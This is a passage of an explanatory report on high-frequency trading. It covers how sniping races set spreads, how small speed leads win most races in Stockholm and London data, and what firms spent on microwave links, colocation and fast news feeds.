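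Unequal speeds also do not change the spread. As in the earlier example with slow firms, a firm that wins fewer races earns less from posting offers and less from sniping, and the two reductions are equal, so fast and slow firms settle on the same half-spread, here 1p. Unequal speeds do change how the firms divide the prize. A firm that won every race would take all £1,200 and keep £1,000 after paying the original cost of speed. Total spending would be far below the prize for as long as the leader stayed ahead, but its rivals could gain up to £1,200 an hour by overtaking it.

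The result changes more if some news is private. Suppose that each hour, besides the 60 public jumps, 12 traders arrive, each with private knowledge that the price is about to move by 3p. The market maker loses to them however fast it is, because it can't cancel in response to news it doesn't have. The half-spread rises to 1.125p and investors pay £1,350 an hour. The informed traders take £225 of this, which leaves £1,125 for the race. Sniping still widens the spread, and the race still does not depend on how fast the firms are as a group. But the spread no longer measures what firms spend on racing, and a rule that ended sniping would not bring the spread to zero.

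Private information also gives speed a possible social use, since trading on it moves prices closer to the truth. *Fast and slow informed trading* (Roşu, 2019) models traders who receive a stream of private signals and process them at different speeds, and finds that the fast ones quickly reveal much of what they know. The value of revealing information early depends on how soon everyone would have known it anyway. In slides on their model, Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2012) quote Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1971 used the word "foreknowledge" for information that will become evident to all in due time. Hirshleifer pointed out that people will spend resources to get it first even when society gains nothing. A firm that reads the Chicago price a few microseconds before its rivals has this kind of foreknowledge. In the limiting case, the sniping model, no firm has a head start and one of them still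 profits.

### How far the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, one choice is best for each party whatever the others do, but when everyone makes it, all end up worse off than if no one had. Budish and colleagues compare investment in speed to this situation, as do Biais and colleagues. The table shows that the comparison holds under some conditions but not others. Its first column of results uses the sniping example with four firms. The other two use the institutions that find a partner nine times in ten, with speed costing them either 10p or 30p a share. All amounts are what one firm or institution has left after paying for speed.

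| Who buys speed | Four trading firms, £200 an hour | Institutions, 10p a share | Institutions, 30p a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this one | £1,000 | 90p | 70p |
| Nobody | £300 | 81p | 81p |
| Everybody | £100 | 35p | 15p |
| Everybody except this one | £0 | 0p | 0p |

The four trading firms are in a true prisoner's dilemma. Buying speed raises a firm's income from £300 to £1,000 an hour if the others stay slow, and from nothing to £100 an hour if the others buy it too. So all four buy, and each makes £200 an hour less than if they had all stayed slow. Once six firms have entered, the dilemma is slightly weaker, because a firm makes nothing whether it stays in the race or drops out.

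Institutions that pay 10p a share for speed face the same prisoner's dilemma, but those that pay 30p do not. At 30p, if nobody else is fast, an institution ends up with 81p by staying slow and 70p by buying speed. If everybody else is fast, it has to buy speed or stop trading. Either all institutions stay slow or all become fast, depending on what each expects the others to do. With these figures, this happens whenever speed costs between 19p and 45p. The 2013 version of *Equilibrium Fast Trading* describes the result as "investment waves", in which institutions buy speed just to keep up. A credible promise by the others to stay slow would prevent a wave, but it would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where it makes buying speed more profitable.

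A truce among trading firms would also have to bind firms that haven't yet entered the market. If nobody needed expensive equipment to compete, newcomers could join cheaply and the £1,200 would be split among more firms, until the original four kept little of what they had gained from the truce.

Even if all the firms agreed to use slow machines, investors would gain nothing. The prisoner's dilemma is among the firms, which waste money they have already collected. With slow machines they would still snipe one another's offers, the half-spread would still be 1p and investors would still pay £1,200 an hour. The firms would keep what they now spend on equipment. To lower the cost to investors, an exchange has to reduce the profit from sniping, which is why Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, where firms that have seen the same news must compete on price.

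## How a tiny lead wins most of the races

In the sniping model all firms are equally fast, so chance decides who wins each race. Real firms differ in speed, which can be measured in absolute or relative terms. A firm's absolute speed is its reaction time in microseconds, and its relative speed is its place in the order from fastest to slowest. If every firm halves its reaction time, their relative speeds stay the same.

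In a first-arrival contest, whoever acts first takes all or nearly all of the prize, however small the lead, so a firm's speed matters only relative to its rivals'. A firm that always reacts in 10 microseconds wins every race against one that always takes 11, even though both are extremely fast by human standards.

### A lead of one microsecond

In practice, delays vary from one race to the next, so the slower firm sometimes wins. Suppose two firms' delays vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 microsecond. The gap between their arrival times then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, microseconds. A firm with an average lead of *d* microseconds wins a share Φ(*d*/1.41) of the races, where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below *x*. The table also covers a race in which the leader faces five rivals that are as fast as one another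 and whose delays vary in the same way.

| Average lead | Leader's wins against one rival | Leader's wins against five rivals | Wins for each of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.5 microseconds | 64% | 29% | 14% |
| 1 microsecond | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 2 microseconds | 92% | 76% | 5% |

With a lead of one microsecond, a firm wins three times as many races as a single rival, or four times as many as each of five rivals. Economists call this pattern winner-take-most, meaning that small differences in performance produce large differences in reward. A firm with a five-microsecond lead already wins 99.98% of two-firm races, so extending the lead to five milliseconds would add almost nothing.

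The value of a lead also depends on how much delays vary. If their standard deviation falls from 1 microsecond to 0.25 microseconds, a firm with a half-microsecond lead wins 92% of two-firm races instead of 64%. A leader can therefore gain by making its delays more consistent, without reducing the average. A slower firm benefits from randomness, and could in principle add more by sending copies of an order through several of the exchange's gateways, hoping one gets through quickly. Aquilina and colleagues found no sign of this in London, and guess that the exchange would have spotted it easily.

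### Rank and revenue in Stockholm

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) offers evidence on whether rank matters as much in real markets. It covers 16 HFT firms trading 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014 and uses the Swedish regulator's records, which name the firms on both sides of a trade. The 2019 journal version reaches the same main conclusions.

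The records didn't give reaction times, so Baron and colleagues inferred them from the time between pairs of trades. When another trader accepts a firm's standing offer, the firm sometimes responds with an order that trades at once. For each firm and month, they collected all such gaps of under a second and took the 0.1th percentile. On this measure, the fastest firm's reaction time dropped from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The average for all the firms stayed near 25 milliseconds, because many of them never tried to keep up.

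Firms with shorter reaction times earned more, but once Baron and colleagues accounted for each firm's speed rank, absolute speed no longer had a reliable effect. The next table gives their estimates by rank, after allowing for absolute speed and trading style. The Sharpe ratio is a firm's average return divided by how much that return varies, so a higher ratio means more return for the risk taken.

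| Speed rank in the month | Revenue per day, kronor | Trading per day, million kronor | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below fifth | 10,900 | 198 | 2.3 |
| Second to fifth | 26,300 | 399 | 7.9 |
| Fastest | 51,000 | 680 | 12.1 |

The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five, with no sign that it took more risk. The amounts are small (51,000 kronor was about $6,500 at the end of 2014) because they cover only 25 stocks in one country.

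Most of the difference in revenue came from trading more. Dividing revenue by volume gives about 55, 66 and 75 kronor per million traded for the three groups, and Baron and colleagues found no stable link between speed and revenue per krona. Their conclusion that the fastest firms capture more opportunities but are no better at judging them may be slightly too strong. In the ten seconds after a top-five firm accepted someone's offer, the price moved about 0.6 basis points further in its favour than after a slower firm's trade. This would be worth some 65 kronor per million traded, a difference that could easily go undetected because the revenue figures are noisy.

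The estimates by rank are imprecise too. The fastest firm's advantage over the rest of the top five could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 49,000 kronor a day. When Baron and colleagues instead ranked firms by how often they were first to post an offer at a price that had just emptied, which requires no clock, the fastest firm's advantage roughly doubled. When they ranked firms by average reaction time instead of best reaction time, the fastest firm had no reliable edge over the others in the top five.

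### When the order changed

A firm with better programmers might be faster and also earn more for reasons other than speed. To isolate the effect of speed, Baron and colleagues studied two occasions, in March 2011 and September 2012, when the Stockholm exchange offered its colocated customers a faster connection. Only some firms benefited immediately, so the speed ranking changed. A firm moved up in three cases and down in four.

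| | Daily revenue before, kronor | Daily revenue after, kronor | Change in amount traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that moved up | 9,500 | 52,800 | +29% |
| Firms that moved down | 31,600 | 32,800 | −11% |

Revenue per krona traded rose in both groups, with no reliable difference between them. This again suggests that a better rank brings more trades, but not ones that earn noticeably more per krona.

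The result rests on only seven cases, and Baron and colleagues call it suggestive. Firms chose whether to pay for the upgrade, so those that did may have been expanding anyway. The firms that moved up in rank had earned much less than the others beforehand, so some of their gain may have been a recovery from a bad month. The comparison also leaves out firms that became faster without changing rank, whose revenue would have been a cleaner test of whether absolute speed alone raises revenue.

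### Newcomers, and a second market

If the fastest firms capture most of the opportunities, a few of them should take most of the revenue. Baron and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. It equals 1 if one firm has everything and 1/*N* if *N* firms have equal shares. The half-yearly averages for revenue ranged from 0.275 to 0.354, about what three or four equal firms would produce, and showed no trend. Luck explains part of this concentration, because the researchers calculated the index daily and even identical firms would earn different amounts on any one day. The index for trading volume, which depends less on luck, ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, equivalent to three to five equal firms.

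HFT firms that were new to a stock earned less from it than established firms did, by 1,900 kronor a day in the first month and 3,050 in the second. In the first month they were also about 1.4 percentage points more likely to give up the stock on any given day, which would add up to about a quarter of newcomers over 21 trading days. They were 44 milliseconds slower than established firms in the first month and 135 milliseconds slower in the second. Firms that far behind were probably not in the races at all. Some newcomers already traded other stocks and were new only to that one, so unfamiliarity may have hurt them as much as slowness did.

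Three of the same researchers had already found a similar pattern in a very different market. In *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014) studied the E-mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 index. Their data ran from August 2010 to August 2012, according to Chief Investment Officer's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). In an earlier draft, *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (2012), they put HFT firms' combined profit from this contract at more than $23 million for August 2010.

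A few firms earned a disproportionate share of revenue in the E-mini. They were faster and mostly accepted other traders' offers instead of posting their own. Swedish shares trade on several exchanges and the E-mini on only one, so the pattern doesn't depend on price differences between exchanges. The median HFT firm also had a high Sharpe ratio, 4.3, so "winner-take-most" fits Baron and colleagues' results better than their own description of the industry as "winner-takes-all".

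### Counting the losers in London

These studies used records of completed trades, so they could show which firms made money but not which firms had raced against them. An order that arrives too late to trade does not change the order book, so it does not appear in ordinary market data. Aquilina and colleagues identified the firms that lost races from the London Stock Exchange's message data, which include the exchange's replies to firms whose orders or cancellations came too late. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain about 2.2 billion messages, covering the shares of the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

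Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when messages met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one of them was trying to take an offer. The others could be trying to take it or to cancel it.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second message came too soon to be a response to the first. The limit was the time the exchange took to answer the first message plus 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction in the data, with a maximum of 500 microseconds in total.

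By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The average share in the FTSE 250, which covers the next 250 companies, had 70. Coincidence can't explain these numbers. If messages arrived at random, a FTSE 100 share would get two messages that could belong to a race within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day.

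The races in a FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, yet they accounted for 22% of the value traded. The median winning margin was 46 microseconds, and the most common was five to ten. Margins look so small partly because wider ones often go uncounted. If the leader is far enough ahead, the other firms can already see that the offer has gone, so they send nothing and there is no failed message.

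A single race was worth very little. Aquilina and colleagues valued the shares at the midpoint between bid and ask ten seconds after the race, and found an average profit of about half a tick a share, or £1.95 per race for all the shares on offer. The median race in a FTSE 100 share made nothing, and one in ten made about £8 or more. Across all the shares studied, about 29% of races lost money by this measure, because the winner has to pay half the spread and the price doesn't always move far enough to cover it. These results are less tidy than the sniping model, in which public news reveals a share's value exactly.

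### The same six firms win and lose

Six firms won about 82% of the races in the table, which covers FTSE 100 shares. In most races, the loser was also one of these six firms. The table counts the firm that sent the first failed message as the loser.

| Firm, by races won | Share of races won | Share of races lost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | 18% |
| Second | 18% | 27% |
| Third | 15% | 19% |
| Fourth to sixth together | 28% | 21% |
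| All others | 18% | 15% |

The six firms account for 85% of losses in these figures and 87% in the paper's own summary. In London, the most successful firm lost almost as often as it won, so it was not unbeatable. A loss shows that a firm took part and arrived close behind the winner, so high shares of both wins and losses mean that the same few firms took part in most of the races. The top firm won 54% of the races in which it was either the winner or the first loser. In the two-firm example, an average lead of 0.14 microseconds would be enough to produce that share.

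The share of races won drops sharply after the sixth firm. The fourth, fifth and sixth firms each won about 9% of races, and the next four each won between 2% and 4%. Around the same time, the head of an American HFT firm told one of the authors that seven firms were in the "lead lap" in the United States. In London, a small lead over the other top firms brought a few more wins, but firms outside the top six rarely won.

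Chance may explain why the leaders took turns winning. Or each may have been quickest to respond to a different kind of news, for instance because one had the best connection to Chicago and another the best to Frankfurt. Shares of wins and losses can't distinguish between these explanations.

The six firms used their speed mainly to snipe. About 90% of races ended with someone taking the offer and 10% with its owner cancelling in time. Four of the six took five times as much in races as others took from them. The other two did more market making, and others took more from them than they took. In the most common kind of race trade, which made up 34% of the volume, one of the four snipers took an offer from a firm outside the top six.

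Being fast reduces the harm market makers suffer from sniping but doesn't prevent it, as the sniping model predicts. When a race threatened their own offers, the top six firms tried to cancel about 35% of the time and other firms about 8%. Yet both groups lost money on offers taken in races, 1.7 basis points for the top six and 1.9 for the rest. In Stockholm, too, the five fastest firms did better than others on the offers they posted, by about half a basis point.

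### The latency arbitrage tax

Aquilina and colleagues divide race profits by trading volume and call the result the latency arbitrage tax. It came to 0.42 basis points of all trading volume, or 0.53 basis points of the volume traded outside races. An investor who traded £1 million outside a race therefore paid about £53 towards racing firms' profits, but did not see it as a separate charge.

Outside races, the half-spread that traders actually paid averaged about 3.2 basis points. The tax is about 17% of this, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would become 17% cheaper if nobody could snipe stale quotes. The estimate assumes that competition would make market makers pass the whole saving on to investors. Their results for all 350 shares show that it also depends heavily on what counts as a race. Only the number of races is for FTSE 100 shares alone.

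| Participants needed, and how close together | Races per share per day | Share of all trading | Tax on all trading, basis points | Possible cut in trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Three, too close to be reacting to each other | 229 | 12% | 0.29 | 10% |
| Two, too close to be reacting to each other (main estimate) | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
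| Two, within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| Two, within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A short window misses races between firms with somewhat different equipment, while a long one may include firms that reacted to separate pieces of news. The 17% is a reasonable middle estimate, but the same messages are consistent with values from 7% to 42%.

The Swedish data offer a rough check. HFT firms' total revenue in Sweden, from races and everything else, was between 0.11 and 0.43 basis points of what other traders bought and sold, while races alone yielded 0.53 in London. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Swedish one subtracts what HFT firms lose to one another and the London one does not. In London, the six leading firms posted about 42% of the offers that racers took. If profits were proportional to volume, excluding that part would lower the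 London figure to about 0.3, which is within the Swedish range. London's race profits are also estimates based on a midpoint price, at which the winner may not have been able to sell.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in Britain yield profits of about £60 million a year. They applied the relationship between race profits and trading volume in London to stock exchanges worldwide and got $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile, their central estimate is about $7 billion. The worldwide figures rely on the assumption that shares elsewhere trade much as they did in London, and they exclude futures, currencies and government bonds, where races may also be common.

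### Since 2015

The London messages are eleven years old, and the Swedish records are nearly as old or older. Their reaction times are certainly out of date, since the fastest response in Frankfurt's 2025 figures took about a tenth as long as the fastest in London in 2015. The shares of races and revenue may have changed less, because in the sniping model the prize does not depend on how fast firms are as a group. But the number of firms able to compete for it could have changed.

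Aquilina and colleagues asked other researchers and regulators to repeat their work, especially for American shares, which trade on many exchanges, and for futures, bonds and currencies. They expected the analysis to be fairly simple but the data to be hard to get, because most regulators did not collect exchange messages and exchanges kept them inconsistently.

Newer timing data cannot fill this gap. In the Chicago data that Maciejewski published in September 2026, the traffic around the shortest intervals between transactions resembles a race after a trade. But Maciejewski leaves open why the orders arrive so close together, and the exchange's public feed doesn't include orders that failed. The feed can show that events have become very closely spaced, but not which firms competed or lost.

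In November 2026, *Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026) still cited the 2015 results for the cost of racing. It compares them with a much smaller figure from Bartlett and McCrary, who studied the official American feed, which combines prices from all the exchanges and is slower than the exchanges' own feeds. They found that the official price was right 97% of the time and that the total gain from trading on its errors was $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trading, or about 0.04 basis points, a tenth of the London tax. Borrill points out that London has no such combined price and that its races were about reaching a single exchange first. Fixing the American feed would therefore do little to stop races of the London kind.

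## What firms bought to gain microseconds

Trading firms have cut their delays by getting news over faster routes, renting space beside the exchange and replacing software with specialised chips. The best-documented spending is on the route from Chicago to New Jersey. News that affects the whole American stock market tends to move index futures first, and these trade in a data centre in Aurora, outside Chicago. The computers that match orders for the shares themselves are in New Jersey, including Nasdaq's in Carteret, about 1,180 kilometres from Aurora. No signal can cover that distance in less than 3.93 milliseconds, the time light takes.

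### From the railway line to the radio tower

A network builder can shorten a signal's travel time by straightening its path or by sending it through air instead of glass fibre. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in air but only about 200 in glass.

The first fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York dates from the mid-1980s. *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016) reports that the cable followed railway lines and dipped south to Pittsburgh, which made it some 480 kilometres longer than the straight line. The straight line to Carteret from the building in central Chicago where these cables start is about 1,120 kilometres, so a signal on the old cable travelled about 1,600 kilometres and took about 8 milliseconds.

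Spread Networks, a private company, spent more than three years developing a more direct cable and opened it in 2010. The cable crosses the Appalachian Mountains and is 825 miles (1,328 kilometres) long, so a signal takes 6.6 milliseconds to travel one way. In its launch announcement, Spread Networks (2010) promised a round trip of 13.33 milliseconds. WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link* quotes one of the company's executives as saying that 13 milliseconds was the fastest realistic time.

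A microwave network relays radio signals from tower to tower in a nearly straight line, through air rather than glass. *Firms race to transmit Wall Street data at nearly light speed* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that by November 2013 a company called Strike was sending data 734 miles (1,181 kilometres) in 4.13 milliseconds. The reported fibre times in the table come from *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2014).

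| Route | Length of path | Distance per millisecond | Calculated one-way time | Reported one-way time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fibre | About 1,600 km | 200 km | 8.0 ms | 7.25–7.95 ms |
| Spread Networks cable | 1,328 km | 200 km | 6.6 ms | 6.65 ms |
| Strike's microwave link | 1,181 km | 300 km | 3.9 ms | 4.13 ms |
| Light in a straight line | 1,180 km | 300 km | 3.9 ms | – |

The table slightly understates the advantage of microwaves, because the cables start in central Chicago, about 60 kilometres closer to New Jersey than Aurora is. Straightening the cable further would not have helped Spread much. Borrill calculates that even a perfectly straight fibre from Aurora would take 5.9 milliseconds.

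Spread's cable may have been the fastest route for only a few months, since Shkilko and Sokolov date the first working microwave network to the end of 2010. Press reports put the cost of the cable at about $300 million. In November 2017 the telecommunications company Zayo agreed to buy Spread for $127 million. The cable then had more than 60 customers and brought in about $22.8 million a year, but over three-quarters of its 432 fibres were idle. Telecom Ramblings' *Spread Networks Gets Bought Out By Zayo* (2017) observed that faster microwave links had made the cable somewhat less attractive. The owners had collected seven years of fees by then, so the sale price alone doesn't show whether they lost money.

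### Planning a line of towers

Microwaves travel in straight lines, so a long hop between two towers has to clear the bulge of the Earth's curvature. Halfway along a hop of *D* kilometres, the bulge is about *D*²/50 metres high. A 60-kilometre hop has to clear about 72 metres, plus any trees and buildings. Even a well-planned route from Chicago to New Jersey therefore needs about 20 hops.

Each hop needs a radio, which delays the signal. Manufacturers had designed their radios for reliability, and nearly all those on sale in 2010 added tens or even thousands of microseconds. At 100 microseconds a hop, 20 hops would add 2 milliseconds, cancelling most of the gain over Spread's cable. Within two years, at least 13 manufacturers had developed faster equipment for this market.

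Trading firms kept their networks secret, often registering them under the names of obscure companies, but American law requires operators to disclose each radio link to get a licence. Laughlin and colleagues used these records to reconstruct 15 complete routes. An earlier version of their paper, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), lists the number of hops in each. One of the best routes, licensed to Jefferson Microwave, had 20 hops and a path of 1,195 kilometres. Assuming a delay of 10 microseconds at each radio, a signal would take 4.19 milliseconds to travel it, with 3.99 spent in the air and 0.20 in the equipment. One of the worst, licensed to SW Networks, had 77 hops and a path of 1,340 kilometres, and a signal would take 5.24 milliseconds.

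At the estimated $250,000 a hop, the slower network would have cost about $19 million to build and the faster one $5 million, so skill in planning a route mattered more than budget. Laughlin and colleagues had a computer plan 7,700 routes using existing towers, and every one was shorter than any route firms had licensed.

The 15 networks had 554 hops in total, so building them would have cost about $139 million. Rent for space on the towers was about $10 million a year, and other running costs probably doubled that. Building the networks and running them for five years would have cost roughly $250 million. Adding Spread's cable brings the total for the route to more than $500 million.

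Much of this was duplication, since the networks all competed to deliver the same Chicago prices. Laughlin and colleagues estimate that the price moves that mattered most to the largest S&P 500 fund carried about one bit of information per second, not much more than Thomas Edison's nineteenth-century stock ticker.

### How much sooner prices responded

Laughlin and colleagues also measured how quickly prices in New Jersey followed those in Chicago, because a licence doesn't prove that a network is running. On 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012, they tracked each change in the price of the E-mini future in Chicago and counted the orders that traders added and withdrew in the S&P 500 fund on Nasdaq during each of the next 30 milliseconds. They averaged these counts over thousands of price changes a day to find when the response began.

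In spring 2010 the first responses came after 7 to 8 milliseconds. This delay fell by about 1 to 1.5 milliseconds around the time Spread opened its cable, and by August 2012 it was 3 to 4 milliseconds. The total fall was about 3 milliseconds, close to what would be expected from the routes' lengths and signal speeds.

Faster links explain only part of this. From about the start of 2012, some responses began less than 3.93 milliseconds after the Chicago trade, before any signal could have arrived. Traders may have predicted the price change from the balance of buy and sell orders in Chicago, or firms may have sent orders to both places on a schedule so that they arrived almost together. Either would make the links look faster than they were.

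By 2013 Strike's link was within about 0.2 milliseconds of the limit, which left little to gain on this route. The Los Angeles Times reported that some firms were considering lasers and high-altitude balloons. Laughlin and colleagues also mentioned hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through an empty channel at close to its speed in a vacuum. Such a fibre would take about 4.4 milliseconds along Spread's path, slightly longer than Strike's link, but fibre can carry far more data and works in bad weather. A chain of radio towers can't span an ocean, so firms still paid for shorter undersea glass cables. One between Singapore and Tokyo reportedly cost $430 million and saved 3 milliseconds.

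### What rain did to trading costs

Bad weather let economists test how the fastest firms' lead affects other traders. Heavy rain or snow on part of the route can disrupt a whole microwave network, and firms that use it then switch automatically to cable. In 2011 and 2012 only a small group of firms had microwave links, so a storm over Ohio removed their lead of about 2 milliseconds without slowing other traders.

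Shkilko and Sokolov collected readings every 15 minutes from 83 weather stations along the route and compared them with trading in the 100 most active exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a company's), most of which tracked share indexes. Under their stricter definition, precipitation was heavy in about a tenth of the intervals, and each episode lasted 49 minutes on average. They controlled for market volatility. Because gloomy weather might also affect traders' moods, they repeated the test using only precipitation in Ohio, which all the networks cross but where few financial firms have offices, and the results held.

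In the published version, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) confirm that New Jersey prices responded to Chicago about 2 milliseconds later in bad weather. Market makers lost up to 6.7% less to prices moving against them after a trade, and investors' trading costs fell by up to 5.2%. The working paper also reports fewer trades during storms, as one would expect if some sniping stopped. Costs in the Chicago futures market did not change, probably because the news that mattered was travelling from Chicago to New Jersey.

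So the storms slowed the fastest firms without speeding up anyone else, yet trading became cheaper. This does not follow from the sniping model, in which unequal speeds do not affect the spread. But real market makers may not be able to switch between posting offers and sniping as easily as the model assumes. If a firm only posts offers, a storm that helps it cancel its offers in time lowers its costs, and competition can lead it to pass part of the saving on to investors.

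The saving was modest, presumably because firms kept racing one another over cable during the storms. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending sniping altogether would save investors in London 17%, more than three times as much, although the two studies cover different markets.

Around the start of 2013, one network operator stopped renting capacity to a few firms and began selling Chicago prices, delivered by microwave, to anyone who subscribed. Shkilko and Sokolov (2017) identify it in a set of slides as McKay Brothers. Others soon copied the offer. Rain then stopped having any measurable effect on trading costs, which were also lower in February to April 2013 than in September to November 2012. Other things may have changed over those months, so the evidence from rain is stronger, but both comparisons suggest that restricting microwave access to a few firms had raised trading costs.

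Bill Harts of the Modern Markets Initiative, a lobby group for HFT firms, saw the study as good news for the industry. He wrote that market quality got worse when only a few firms had microwave links and recovered once access became common. But if market quality only returned to its earlier level, investors ended up about where they had started, after the industry had committed roughly $250 million to towers.

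### Renting a place beside the exchange

The last part of the journey is inside the exchange's data centre, where firms can pay for more than one level of speed. The Stockholm exchange similarly sold two rounds of faster connections. The next table compares monthly charges at the New York Stock Exchange's data centre in Mahwah, New Jersey, from NYSE's *Connectivity Fee Schedule* (2026). These charges cover only the connection, and the owner of a data feed charges separately for the data.

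| Connection | Slower option | Faster option |
|---|---|---|
| To NYSE's trading systems, at 10 gigabits per second | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| To prices from the Chicago futures exchange | $3,000 by cable | $6,000 by wireless |
| To prices from Nasdaq | $3,000 by cable | $8,500 by wireless, or $11,000 for a version that specialised chips produce |

NYSE also charges between $900 and $1,200 a month per kilowatt of power for the cabinet that houses a firm's computers. A firm with one eight-kilowatt cabinet and the fastest option in each row would pay $50,600 a month, or about $607,000 a year, before buying data or computers or hiring anyone. This would give it fast access to only one group of exchanges, since Nasdaq and several others match orders elsewhere in New Jersey.

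Firms can pay to shorten the trips between these sites too. By Borrill's figures, light travels the 56 kilometres between Mahwah and Carteret in 186 microseconds through air and about 280 through glass. A private wireless link therefore saves at most about 94 microseconds, and NYSE charges $10,000 a month for one at the lowest capacity and $45,000 at the highest.

Within the building, equal-length cables like Frankfurt's keep customers from competing for the cabinets nearest the matching engine. Without them, a firm 100 metres closer would gain about half a microsecond, enough to win 64% of races in the earlier two-firm example. Borrill relays an account by John Lockwood, an engineer at the trading-technology company Algo-Logic Systems, that switches inside an exchange can put orders out of sequence, so the exchange timestamps each order as it crosses the boundary and sorts them again before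 matching.

Firms also buy direct data feeds, which send an exchange's prices straight to the customer. In 2015 and 2016, these prices arrived within tens of microseconds, while the official combined feed took about 1,128 microseconds. The combined feed has since become faster.

Firms with equal cables can still compete on how quickly their own machines respond, and some of that speed costs little money. Maciejewski's receiver achieved a one-microsecond update time because a single part of the program both read each packet and updated the order book. The same work took about 7 microseconds when one part handed the packet to another.

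To go much faster, firms use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer can rearrange for one task. Data passes straight through those circuits, whereas an ordinary processor works through a list of instructions. The AMD chip in STAC's test was an FPGA. Changing a strategy can mean redesigning the circuits, so FPGAs suit simple decisions that rarely change.

### Buying the news at its source

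Towers and chips help a firm only after news is released, and a firm can gain more by already having the news at that moment. At 2 pm on 18 September 2013, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced an unexpected decision on interest-rate policy. According to Laughlin and colleagues, some HFT firms had learned of it earlier on condition that they not act before 2 pm. Heavy trading began within about a millisecond of 2 pm in both Chicago and New Jersey. Light needs about three milliseconds to travel from Washington to Chicago, so the news must already have been there.

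Since 1 August 2026, traders have also been able to buy faster access to Donald Trump's social media posts. The seller, Trump Media & Technology Group, runs Truth Social, and Trump is the company's dominant shareholder. Its service, Truth API, sends posts directly to customers' computers in a form that programs can read. Access to posts from the ten most popular accounts costs $60,000 to $100,000 a month, according to Axios' *Wall Street finds new edge behind Trump's presidential paywall* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company had more than ten customers by 10 August, most of them HFT firms.

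Accounts differ on what these customers are buying. Fortune describes access to posts milliseconds before the platform publishes them to everyone else. *Trump's Truth Social users will be able to pay for faster access* (Sophia and Ahmed, Reuters) describes a feed that is faster than an ordinary phone notification, which need not mean seeing a post before publication. X and other platforms sell similar feeds (Euronews, 2026). But Trump's posts can announce tariffs and military action, and he both makes those decisions and profits from the sale. In *Truth Social is selling faster access to Trump posts. Is that legal?*, published later in August, de Vise (2026) reported on the legal and ethical questions this raised.

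If all subscribers receive a post at the same moment, none of them gains a lead, but each has to pay to avoid falling behind. The seller can charge a firm up to what it would lose without the feed. Ten customers would bring in between $7.2 million and $12 million a year, about what a microwave network cost to build, and Trump Media did not have to build towers. The feed is worth more the longer nonsubscribers have to wait, so the company has little reason to speed up free access.

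### Who kept the money

On the Chicago route, spending and profit look roughly equal. Laughlin and colleagues attribute 20 billion shares of trading in the S&P 500 fund to firms reacting to Chicago prices. If the firms earned 2.5 cents a share, equivalent to the smallest price step in the futures contract, they made about $500 million, close to the cost of the cable and the towers. This fits the sniping model, in which firms spend all the profit on speed, but the match may be a coincidence. At the $75 million a year that Budish and colleagues estimated for a similar trade, the total over the same period would be only about $170 million. Both totals leave out profits from the many other shares and funds traded using the same networks.

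Trading firms' combined revenue was falling while they built the towers. The 2013 version of Laughlin and colleagues' paper cites an analyst's estimate that HFT revenue in American shares fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012, because of stronger competition and lower trading volume. These totals don't show the large differences between firms, like those in Stockholm.

Network builders were the least secure, because a faster route could take away their main selling point at any time. Spread's owners sold it for less than half the cable's reported cost. McKay Brothers sold the same prices to everyone, so it did not depend on keeping a few customers ahead of the rest.

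Exchanges face less competition for this business because, although anyone can plan a straighter line of towers, only NYSE can rent out space beside its own matching engine. That space is scarce enough that NYSE limits each purchase to four cabinets when 40 or fewer are free. NYSE raised its monthly fees for network connections by 9.1% to 11.1% in 2025, according to a filing with the SEC. The fee schedule doesn't show how many customers pay these prices or what the service costs to run, so NYSE's profit from speed could be large or small. But its income doesn't depend on which firm wins the races, which gives it a reason to keep selling speed.

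## Whether a speed lead lasts or grows

Exchanges, chip makers and network operators sell speed to any firm that will pay, so a firm that gets ahead can expect its rivals to buy the same equipment. Its lead may then follow one of three patterns:

- A one-off gain lasts until rivals copy the improvement. The firm keeps the money it made in the meantime, but the lead is gone.
- A maintained lead lasts for as long as the firm keeps paying for new improvements, which cost it about as much as they would cost anyone else.
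- A self-feeding lead brings in money, data or customers that make the next improvement easier for the leader than for its rivals, so the gap widens.

A simple calculation separates them. Suppose that each year rivals close a fraction *k* of the gap and the leader's fresh spending adds *s* to it. The lead also brings in enough to add a further *g* for every unit of lead. If the lead is *L* this year, next year it will be:

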